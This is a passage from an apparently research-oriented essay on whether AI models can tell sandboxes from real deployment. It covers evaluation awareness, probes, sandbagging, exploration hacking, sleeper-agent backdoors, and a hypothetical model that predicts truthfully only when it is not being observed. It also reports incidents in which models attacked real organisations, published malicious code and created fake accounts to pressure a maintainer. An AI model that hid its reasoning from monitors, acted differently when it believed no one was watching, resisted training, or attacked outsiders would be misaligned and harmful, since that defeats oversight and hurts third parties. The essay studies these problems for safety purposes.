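Both sets contain the same kinds of task, so the environment is the main remaining clue that a session is an evaluation. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. However, when the scaffold ran tasks that gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model tested rated those sessions as more like an evaluation than real sessions. The models often cited the high stakes in their explanations.

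A model that scores below chance may still be able to tell the sessions apart, since one that picked the wrong session every time would be detecting a difference but misinterpreting it. Also, the real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judging model had produced the re-created ones itself, so some comparisons may have depended on which model produced each session.

The result has not held up well for newer models. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. They measured the realism win rate, which is how often a model ranks the simulated session as more realistic than the real one. A perfect simulation would score 50%. Even with the best single method for improving realism, the rate was below 20% for Claude Sonnet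 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, so these models picked out the real session more than four times in five. The simulators and sessions also differed between the studies, so better models may not fully explain the change.

### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure awareness is to ask the model about two transcripts, as above, or to ask it after a single session whether that session was an evaluation. This measures whether the model can recognise an evaluation when prompted, which it may not have done while it was working. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what their challenge was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, but it had raised that possibility unprompted in 2% of runs. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat prompted detection as closer to an upper bound on awareness.

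It isn't a strict upper bound, though, because a model could answer wrongly to hide its awareness. An agent at work can also investigate, which a model reading a finished transcript can't do. In one AISI run, Claude Opus 5 considered checking whether a website's security certificate would pass a real cryptographic test, since a failure would show that the site was fake.

Researchers can instead read the reasoning that a model writes while it works. This captures what occurs to the model unprompted, but gives only a lower bound, because a model can believe something without writing it down. Three further problems make the lower bound less reliable:

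- The researchers may not have the reasoning. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the AISI case study, but its reasoning wasn't available to the researchers.
- The program that scans the reasoning may miss things. When Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues scanned whole transcripts of GPT-6 Astra, their tools sometimes overlooked statements that the environment was simulated, because this model reasons so differently from earlier ones. They now also check each message and block of reasoning separately.
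- The simulator may have removed the evidence. In the AISI scaffold, it can rewind the conversation when the model becomes suspicious and try something else, so the final version contains less suspicion than the whole run did.

How often a model mentions being tested is a lower bound on how often it notices, and this bound may also be getting looser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If a later model mentioned tests less often, it might be noticing fewer of them or it might have stopped mentioning them. The research organisation METR (2026) similarly argues that if future models showed much less bad behaviour, they might have learned to evade detection.

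Probing tries to get around what the model chooses to say by looking at its internal activity. In the simplest version, researchers run the model on many sandbox sessions and many real ones and record a list of numbers $z$ from inside the network each time. They then fit a classifier

$$P(\text{sandbox} \mid z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from the fitting, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the classifier works on new sessions, the model's activity contains information that separates sandboxes from real use. This doesn't show that the model has drawn the conclusion. If every sandbox session contains a "network unreachable" error, the classifier may respond to the words of the error. Testing it on sandboxes with quite different clues would help to rule this out.

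Baek and colleagues illustrate how hard such activity is to interpret, though they studied why models behave better under monitoring, not whether they can detect a test. They broke down the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, into features that each tend to respond to some theme. Then they had the model process stored responses from an earlier experiment, in which the prompt said either that the conversation was monitored or that it was private. Features connected with getting caught had average activations of 0.15 in the monitored condition and 0.14 in the private one. Because the averages are so close, Baek and colleagues suggest that the features respond to text that both prompts share. The first number alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the model was worried about monitoring.

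### How often models notice

An awareness rate means little without the rate in real use. A model that calls everything a test will be right about every test and still can't tell them apart. The best comparison of this kind comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had GPT-5.2 write the next reply. They compared these simulated deployments with real traffic and with a range of conventional tests, using three measures:

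| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The rates in the simulated deployments were all within 2.6 times those in real conversations, so the judging model classified at most 14% of the simulated deployments as tests ($5.38\% \times 2.6$).

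This shows that a simulation can come close to real use in an easy case. Everything except the last reply was a real conversation, so there was little for the model to notice. A sandbox for training on consequences has to respond to whatever the agent does, including actions no one took in the original session.

Running real software doesn't stop a model from recognising a test if the request already looks like an exercise. The conventional tests included SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real code repositories, and the model recognised those sessions about as reliably as the exam questions. Its reasoning suggests that it mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as a request to put the answer in a file called `solution.py`.

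Newer results for agents are less favourable than those for chat. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had models write the next turn, with a language model simulating the tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. But the original sessions came from a mix of models, and Astra may mention tests more often in real use too. In a head-to-head comparison, which OpenAI considers more informative, a judge model mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from a perfect simulation. A related measure, how often grading or monitoring comes up in the reasoning, was almost identical in simulation and real use.

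A model told that it is in real use may still classify its input as a test. Even when the system prompt described a deployment, the models that Baek and colleagues tested classified 15% to 55% of messages as part of an evaluation. These classifications were correct, since the messages were synthetic. GPT-5 had written the paragraphs, and the researchers had attached them to programming questions at random, so the combinations may have looked odd. The study also had no real conversations for comparison, and the models might have classified those as evaluations just as often. The difference between versions of the same models is more informative. Versions that reason before answering called the messages evaluations more often than versions that don't, by 9 to 31 percentage points. An agent that reasons carefully about the effects of its actions may well also reason about whether it is in a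 sandbox.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between a model considering that something is simulated and a model stating it, which they define as adopting it as a working assumption. Seven of the eight models stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and the two statements often appeared in the same run. The exception, GPT-6 Astra, stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others.

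Calling a tool result fabricated is a stronger claim than calling GitHub simulated. The organisers of a hacking competition might well build an imitation of GitHub, so a sensible participant would consider that possibility even in a real competition. A fabricated tool result means that no computer ran the command. Astra was right that the results were fabricated, because a language model wrote every reply. In one run, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, because it reasoned that no simulator could have the site's genuine security certificate.

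It is therefore unsafe to assume that current models will mistake a language-simulated environment for a real one. The evidence applies less to sandboxes that run real software. Such a sandbox would have immediately exposed GitHub's simulated certificate as fake, but it wouldn't have contained the faulty CAPTCHA unless the developers had written it.

### What makes a simulation harder to recognise

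Developers can start from real sessions, as OpenAI did. Ahlqvist and colleagues also describe a method called LURE, which replays a real agent session and adds the test question at the end. Both methods give the model a real history, including typing errors and abandoned attempts. For the disk-space sandbox, developers could use a snapshot that includes command histories, logs and half-finished scripts as well as the files the task needs. Replay works less well the further the agent departs from the original session.

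For those departures, OpenAI's researchers gave their tool simulator four resources: the original session, a container with the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. Each resource helped on its own, and together they made the simulated sessions almost impossible to tell from real ones, as described under premise 2. The container is itself a small sandbox, since the simulator can run a command there and return the actual output.

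Another approach is to run the model in the program it works in after release. Souly, Kirk and colleagues built an imitation of Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated sessions from the imitation as less like an evaluation than sessions from the original test program 74% of the time. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran each model inside its developer's actual coding program, so the instructions, tool descriptions and automatic reminders were real. The realism win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three models were too small to rule out chance, and the models mentioned tests in their reasoning about as often as before. This method takes little extra work for a sandbox, because developers can use the same harness in training and in real use.

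Spending more computation on each simulated reply also helps. The simulator drafts a reply, a copy of the model under test criticises whatever looks artificial, the simulator revises the draft, and the copy picks the more convincing version. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran two rounds of this on each of four parallel drafts and kept the overall winner:

| Model | Realism win rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
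| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

These are real improvements, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised the simulation more than 90% of the time. The same model helped choose the replies and judged the result, so some of the gain may reflect that model's standard of realism.

An earlier version of the method shows why developers shouldn't rely on what models write in their reasoning. After eleven rounds of criticism, Claude Opus 4.7's score for stated evaluation awareness fell from 19% to under 1%, but the realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%. A developer who read only the reasoning would think the problem was solved, although the model could still pick out the simulation 89% of the time when asked.

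The extra realism also made the simulated sessions drift away from the scenarios that the researchers wanted to test, because what looks realistic often isn't what the scenario calls for. A simulator that revises its replies until they look ordinary could easily remove the unusual effect that a consequence label was supposed to record. Developers should therefore limit such revision to things like the user's messages and leave the output of executed commands unchanged.

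Correcting errors alone seems to have limited effect. Before the tests described above, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues had given their simulator tools for calculating values such as checksums, warned it about its common mistakes, and let it go back and fix replies that the model had found suspicious. Astra still called its tool results fabricated in most runs.

### High-stakes tasks look like tests

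Tasks in which an agent could do serious damage are rare in real use and common in tests. A model that knows this can suspect a test from the task alone, even in a perfect copy of the server. Souly, Kirk and colleagues accept that this may be unavoidable, but they argue that it matters less if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model will then be equally suspicious there.

Bayes' rule shows what realism can and can't do here. Let $c$ be the clues in the environment. The model's odds that it is in a test are

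$$\frac{P(\text{test} \mid \text{task}, c)}{P(\text{real} \mid \text{task}, c)} = \frac{P(\text{test} \mid \text{task})}{P(\text{real} \mid \text{task})} \times \frac{P(c \mid \text{test}, \text{task})}{P(c \mid \text{real}, \text{task})}.$$

A more realistic sandbox brings the last fraction closer to 1. It does nothing to the fraction before it, which depends on how often such tasks are tests. Suppose the network is blocked in 80% of tests and 20% of real settings, and the model knows this. With invented figures for the tasks, it should believe that it is in a test with these probabilities:

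| Task | Network blocked | Network open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (10% are tests) | 31% | 3% |
| High-stakes (99% are tests) | 99.7% | 96% |

The model rates the high-stakes task as almost certainly a test, even on a real server with an open network. This is better for premise 5 than it sounds, because a model that classifies nearly every such task as a test has little basis for answering differently when the effects are real.

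The reply is incomplete, however, because developers would never see how the model answers when it is convinced that the stakes are real. Real use can supply evidence that no sandbox contains, such as months of correspondence with the same people. The reply also holds only if the high-stakes tasks in the sandbox resemble those in real use, and many scenarios in alignment tests, such as an open invitation for the model to copy itself elsewhere, hardly ever come up in ordinary work.

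Sandboxed tasks that train a model to predict consequences are easier to pass off as real use than most alignment tests, because the request can be ordinary. For example, an agent might be asked to free some disk space when one folder holds another team's files, and it may or may not look in that folder. Those files might still look planted, so developers should copy such cases from past incidents, including the irrelevant details, rather than invent them.

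The proposal adds a clue if developers ask the agent to predict its effects only during training and tests, because the agent can then infer from the request that it is not in real use. Developers can remove this clue by also asking for a prediction before every action in real use, including routine ones. They can also make real use look more like the sandbox by using the same harness, message formats and network restrictions. This makes it harder for a model to treat the two differently, but it also makes it easier to mistake a real server for a copy.

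## Whether a model could predict truthfully only in the sandbox

Suppose two models can both accurately predict what deleting the cache will do. The plain predictor always reports its actual prediction. The split predictor does so only when it classifies the effects as simulated. When it classifies them as real, it reports a 50% chance that another team's job will break instead of its actual prediction. Premise 5 holds only for the plain predictor, but both models get the same sandbox scores.

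To see why, let $q_\theta(x, c)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives when it faces question $x$ and sees clues $c$ about its surroundings. Under the Brier score, sandbox training lowers

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q_\theta(x, c_{\text{sandbox}}) - y)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the recorded outcome. The answer on the real server, $q_\theta(x, c_{\text{real}})$, doesn't appear in this expression. If the true chance of damage is 0.9, both models answer 0.9 in the sandbox and have the same average penalty of 0.09, however many runs the developers add.

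The tie ends if the split predictor mistakes a share $m$ of sandboxes for real servers. It answers 0.5 in those sandboxes, which adds $0.16m$ to its average penalty and gives training an error to correct. The split predictor therefore needs a cue that almost never appears in a sandbox. It also needs a reason to feign ignorance, and training must leave its rule intact.

### Cues that developers cannot fake

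A split predictor can get a perfect sandbox score even if its cue misses most real servers, as long as the cue never leads it to mistake a sandbox for a real server. It would then predict truthfully in most real use and feign ignorance only when it had overwhelming evidence that it was on a real server.

Developers can remove many clues by making the sandbox more realistic, but there is some evidence they can't produce. The LessWrong forum post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* describes a hypothetical model that behaves badly only once somebody has factored RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. The factors would be easy to check by multiplication, but finding them is far beyond today's computers. Developers therefore can't show the model this cue in training, and even a tester who understood the model perfectly couldn't write an input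 that triggers the bad behaviour.

The post suggests letting the tester change the model's internals instead. If some part of the network amounts to "if RSA-2048 is factored, behave badly", a small edit might remove the condition. This assumes that a similar edit would not corrupt a well-behaved model just as easily.

Adding random noise to a model's weights is a crude version of this idea. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tried it on a model they had trained to write faulty code when there were signs of a safety test. Moderate noise temporarily improved the model's code when those signs were present, but only worsened it when they were absent. In Taylor and colleagues' underperforming models, the best accuracy under noise averaged 1.09 times the normal accuracy on tasks where the models held back, and 1.04 times on tasks where they didn't. That difference is too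 small and inconsistent to identify a split predictor.

Events after the training date are weaker evidence that a model is outside the sandbox than a factored number is, because developers can set the sandbox's clock forward and invent some news that the model can't check. They would find it harder to invent months of consistent emails, software updates and outside events.

The cues that are hardest to fake in a sandbox may also be the least useful to a model that predicts truthfully only there. If a model waited to see the factors of RSA-2048 before predicting falsely, it would predict truthfully on every real server until somebody factored the number. A cue that is common in real use but missing from sandboxes, such as months of correspondence, would be more worrying.

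A model's internal activity can also reflect a cue that its output doesn't mention. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction in each model's internal activity from 16 pairs of short prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then used this direction to tell real chats from questions in an honesty test. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen chat scored as more like real use than a randomly chosen test question in over 70% of comparisons.

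The models' written responses were a poor guide to this internal signal. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test showed no sign that it suspected a test. The correlation between written signs of suspicion and the internal signal stayed below 0.19, and for most models it was no stronger than the correlation between those signs and a random direction.

The signal may partly reflect topic and format, since people's chats differ from test questions in both. A control with random directions doesn't rule this out. Even if the signal represents being tested, accuracy just above 70% would be too low for a split predictor, which has to recognise nearly every sandbox. But the distinction was present in two models before any fine-tuning, so training on sandbox labels wouldn't have to create it.

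### Reasons to hold back

A gate gives the agent a possible motive to leave out bad effects, since doing so gets more actions approved. Training on sandbox labels penalises these omissions. But if developers also train the agent on other tasks where the gate is active and nobody scores the predictions, it could learn to be truthful in the sandbox and vague on those tasks. Developers can remove this incentive by scoring predictions in every training environment that has a gate.

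Models might also reason that they should underperform. Jang and colleagues tested this with biology questions whose answers could help someone make a weapon, in a scenario where high scores would lead to shutdown or retraining. When the prompt included little information about the training, models mostly answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons. When it also encouraged strategic thinking and included a plan for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45.

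In another version, twelve models had to discover the facts about their training by reading files. A judge model classified 23.3% of responses as deliberate attempts to avoid a training update when the files gave full information, and 17.9% when the files gave the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason about resisting training but are not inclined to do it. Many models did reason about their situation without answering worse, but 17.9% is a high rate for behavior that models are said not to show spontaneously, even in a scenario built to give them a reason for it.

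Both experiments tested performance on exam questions, and neither gave the models a reason to hide the effects of their own actions. The scenario also made underperforming an obvious response, while an agent that frees disk space has much less to gain from underperforming.

### Does behaviour change with belief?

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) provides some evidence that models act differently when they suspect a test. The study gave six models ordinary requests in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as a request to light a candle beneath a curtain. Depending on the setting, the model either gave a single answer about what a robot should do or controlled the robot one command at a time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took the hazardous action in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the rest.

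This looks like a model that behaves better under observation, but the mix of settings could account for nearly all of it. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 18% of single-answer episodes and 64% of step-by-step ones. Across the models with visible reasoning, suspicion appeared in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step ones. There were twice as many single-answer episodes, so they made up about 86% of the suspicious ones. If DeepSeek's suspicious episodes were divided in the same way, we would expect an unsafe rate of

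$$0.86 \times 18\% + 0.14 \times 64\% \approx 24\%,$$

even if suspicion had no effect at all. Comparing episodes within each setting would be more informative.

Suspecting a test also doesn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to follow the instruction, and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

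*SayDo* measures unsafe actions, but a model can correctly predict a danger and go ahead anyway. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. An overseer who read those warnings would have known what was about to happen, so in these cases the model chose badly but didn't hide the danger.

Heidari and colleagues came closer to changing a model's belief directly. They pushed the internal activity of four models towards the evaluation side of their direction while the models wrote. This generally made the models mention tests more often, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The result is about statements of being tested, and the same push might not change a model's prediction about a deleted file.

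None of these studies compared the accuracy of consequence predictions when a model believes the effects are real with its accuracy when it believes they are simulated. Developers could run this comparison without risking any real damage:

1. They take a few hundred sandbox cases with known labels, including many in which an action harms someone else.
2. They show the model each case twice, in separate sessions, with clues that suggest a sandbox in one and a real server in the other. The files, settings and proposed action stay the same.
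3. They check which belief the model formed, by asking other copies of it or by reading its internal activity.
4. They compare the two predictions for each case, above all on effects that would make a gate block the action.

If the model mentions the other team's job less often when it believes the server is real, the reason can't be that it lacks knowledge. If the predictions match, that is good evidence that the model isn't using these clues to decide when to predict truthfully, though it could still be using a cue that the developers couldn't imitate.

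### Whether training removes the rule

Researchers have hidden abilities in models to test whether later training exposes them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. For tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. This fine-tuning also improved performance on other kinds of problem, and even recovered abilities locked with a different password.

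Jang and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that makes them misbehave when a trigger appears. Reinforcement learning on prompts without the trigger largely failed to remove the bad behaviour.

The two results are compatible because the later training covered different kinds of inputs. Greenblatt and colleagues trained on prompts without the password, where their models performed below their ability. The sleeper agents were trained further only on inputs where they already behaved well. A split predictor in a sandbox is like the sleeper agents, because it already predicts truthfully there and the labels have nothing to correct.

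Taylor and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with two models they had trained to underperform. One held back on many tasks, including science questions. A single demonstration of a science question raised its score on a hacking test by 17% and its tic-tac-toe score by 41%. The other model held back only on the hacking test, and demonstrations of other tasks barely raised its hacking score. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could perform well wherever it detects training and keep underperforming elsewhere, which is what the split predictor does.

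Reinforcement learning can fail even when training includes the relevant inputs. Jang and colleagues studied "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying the answers that training would reinforce. They trained Qwen3-14B to write code with subtle bugs whenever a program imported Inspect, a tool for running safety tests. Its code passed about 65% of the test cases without this trigger and about 20% with it. When the researchers then rewarded correct code, a version weakly trained to write bugs recovered much of its ability, but a strongly trained version kept its low pass rate wherever the trigger appeared. During a single training run on biology questions, another model improved in ordinary contexts and got worse in those it took for an evaluation.

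These models hold back when they see signs of a test, not signs of reality as the split predictor does. The experiment still shows that one model can learn from training in one context and resist it in another. However, the researchers deliberately built in the resistance, and every successful case used the same family of models.

How a model holds back greatly affects whether reinforcement learning can correct it. Jang and colleagues trained one model to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and another to choose the shortest answer. The first varied its choices, sometimes picked the right one, and rose from 25% accuracy to over 50% under reinforcement learning. The second didn't improve, even though it followed its rule less reliably, because its attempts were so alike that the algorithm had little to reinforce. The same is true of a model that always answers 0.5. Reinforcement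 learning might therefore not stop a model that predicts truthfully only in the sandbox from holding back on real cases, even if those cases came up in training.

Fine-tuning on correct examples doesn't depend on which answers the model generates during training. After ten steps, the model that resisted on biology questions rose from 80% to 98% accuracy in the contexts where it had held back. The strongly trained coding model recovered after about 100 steps on examples from a smaller model. Next-token loss on consequence labels should have the same advantage, provided the examples include cases the model takes for real.

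### One general predictor or two

One might reply that ordinary training favours the plain predictor. A split predictor has to do everything the plain one does, and also detect real use and override its answer there. This extra ability does not improve its score in the sandbox, so training does not select for it. The models in these experiments learned their rules only because someone trained them to follow those rules.

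*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supports this reply. In that work, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. Each conversation began with a trigger, such as a random code or a date in 2031. The researchers wanted the bad advice to appear only after the trigger, but without an extra term in the training loss, it also appeared in other contexts. The link to the trigger was weakest when the trigger was a string of digits.

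A developer wants truthful prediction to leak from sandbox training into other contexts. The sandbox's clues are like the trigger. The Llama model had a normal way of giving advice before the fine-tuning, so training with the trigger partly displaced an existing habit in contexts that the training never covered.

Another LessWrong post, *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, also reports difficulty training models to underperform in a way that survives even weak countermeasures. But the post shows that a countermeasure's apparent success can be misleading. When models underperformed because they were instructed to, the countermeasures worked by damaging their ability to follow instructions and did not teach them any aversion to underperforming.

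The reply gives good reason to expect that sandbox training won't create a split predictor, but weaker reason to expect that it will remove a split that arose elsewhere, for example from tasks with a gate and no labels. Sandbox training doesn't penalize the override, so the override can disappear only as a side effect of other changes. Leakage may remove it, but the sleeper agents and the selective underperformer of Taylor and colleagues show that sometimes it doesn't.

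Developers also can't count on finding the override by inspection. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes for sandbagging and deception work differently from model to model and perform poorly on kinds of deception they weren't built for.

### Mixing in real labels

The most direct remedy is to make some of the training cases real. Suppose that a share $r$ of the model's real predictions later receive labels, and that the model can't tell which. In the Brier example, feigning ignorance raises the penalty on a labelled question by 0.16, so the pretence costs on average

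$$0.16\,r$$

per real question. If developers label 5% of cases, the cost is 0.008 per question. This is small, but the plain predictor doesn't pay it, and each labelled case trains the model directly on an input where it was holding back.

If training also rewards the model for getting actions past a gate, the cost has to exceed that gain. Let $g$ be the average extra task reward that the pretence earns per question, and let $w$ be the weight on the prediction score. Truthful prediction pays better when

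$$0.16\,r\,w > g.$$

With $w = 1$ and $g = 0.02$, developers would have to label more than 12.5% of real cases. They could also raise $w$, or stop rewarding the agent for tasks it completes by getting a misleading prediction past the gate.

The model must not be able to guess which cases developers will label. If they label only reversible actions, a split predictor can be truthful about renaming a folder and vague about deleting one. Developers should therefore choose the cases at random after the model has made its prediction, and include deletions and other high-stakes actions.

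Waiting for real outcomes would bring back the delays that the sandbox was meant to avoid. Developers can avoid much of the delay by separating the place where the model makes its prediction from the place where they get the label:

1. The agent works on the real server and predicts the effects of deleting the cache.
2. The developers save the agent's history and take a snapshot of the server before anything runs.
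3. They delete the cache in a copy made from the snapshot, run the nightly jobs there, and record the effects.
4. They add the real history, with the recorded effects as the correct answer, to the next round of training.

A training example taken from real use contains all the clues the model saw when it made its prediction. Using such examples works even if a gate blocked the action, and it doesn't require the developers to damage anything. It also weakens the argument from cues that nobody can fake. If the factors of RSA-2048 appear in an agent's real history, the training data will include them. Predictions made between the cue's first appearance and the model's next update would still be unprotected.

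The same labels can reveal, before any retraining, whether a model predicts truthfully only in the sandbox. In the example with a 0.9 chance of damage, a truthful model's penalty per question has a standard deviation of 0.24. If a model always feigned ignorance on the real server, its average penalty would exceed a truthful model's by two standard errors after about nine labelled questions. If it feigned ignorance on only a tenth of questions, developers would need about 900. A worse score on real cases could come from honest unfamiliarity with the company, so to rule that out, developers would have to repeat the same cases with clues that suggest a sandbox.

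A copy made from a snapshot still has the gaps described under premise 2. When a label omits a broken job, training will reward the split predictor for not mentioning it. For effects that the copy misses, developers still need some outcomes from the real setting, and they have to wait for them.

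## When models take real systems for simulated ones

Premise 5 can also fail in the opposite direction. The split predictor recognises the real server and leaves out effects it could predict. Another model might mistake the real server for a copy and mislead an overseer even though it reports every effect it predicts. In the disk-space example, it could predict the state difference correctly, including the loss of the cache and the failure of the second team's job, but wrongly add that no real person will lose anything because the team is part of an exercise.

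### Seven test runs that reached real organisations

Models mistook real systems for simulated ones several times in 2026, with real victims. The best-documented cases are in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of them, which it groups into three incidents, a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

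Each run was a hacking exercise in which the model had to find a secret text on a fictional company's machine. The model was told in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and was given no limits on where it could look. But a configuration error had left the internet open. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that it had missed in its first search. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

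| Model | Runs | What it did | How it read the signs of reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | Treated the machine as part of the exercise, but never called it simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company that shared the fictional target's name and took user data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
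| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran | Suspected that the internet was real, then decided that it was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application | Decided that the internet was a replica, later recognised a real company and stopped |

Only Mythos 5 and the research model took real systems for simulated ones. Opus 4.7 was wrong about permission, so teaching it to recognise real systems would not have helped. When Anthropic paused its run at various points and asked, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation. In replays, adding a record that showed a long-established business hardly changed how often the model acted against the company (67% with the record, 69% without it). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to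 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model did nothing beyond reading. A forceful note from the operator cut it to zero.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 came closer to the right answer, reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack. It then concluded that the systems were simulated, partly because they gave the year as 2026. The date was correct. A model's training data ends before anyone uses the model, so in real use the date is normally later than the training data suggests.

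In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped on its own once it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment, for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on the models' own statements about them.

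### Editing an agent's summary of its own work

UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. During a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. In this case the model's internet access was intentional, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, The Record reports.

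At first, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed that it was in a fictional test. It called its early analysis "a mixed picture", as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. In the full investigation, which AISI released in October, Järviniemi and colleagues tried to settle the question by experiment, using the summaries that models normally write during long runs. When a transcript gets too long, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary alone, so editing the summary changes what the agent remembers.

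1. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that the attack would have consequences for real people.
3. In some copies, they let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns. A language model wrote the tools' replies, so nothing reached the internet.
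4. In other copies, they asked the model a direct question instead, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample, counting preparation for a further harmful action as continuing. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

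The prohibition clearly had a large effect, but with so few samples the true attack rate under it could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model's notes contradicted each other. An operator would normally put a prohibition in the instructions, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, and a model might obey it more reliably there. These points don't explain the result for the 16 clarifications very well, because a person who read in their own notes that the target was a real outsider would at least stop to check.

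Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The other five were Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

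In a separate set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic also replayed AISI's incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays, so the situation alone did not force the behaviour.

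All these experiments ran in simulations, so a model that called its target simulated was right. A model might behave better with a real target, although Mythos 5 had attacked a real one in the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems sensible for Mythos 5, which has said it was in a simulation when it wasn't.

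### Honest mistake or motivated reasoning

The models may have made an honest mistake, weighing the evidence fairly but wrongly concluding that the systems were simulated. Their actions would have been acceptable if that had been true. Alternatively, they may have engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring that conclusion because it let them finish their tasks.

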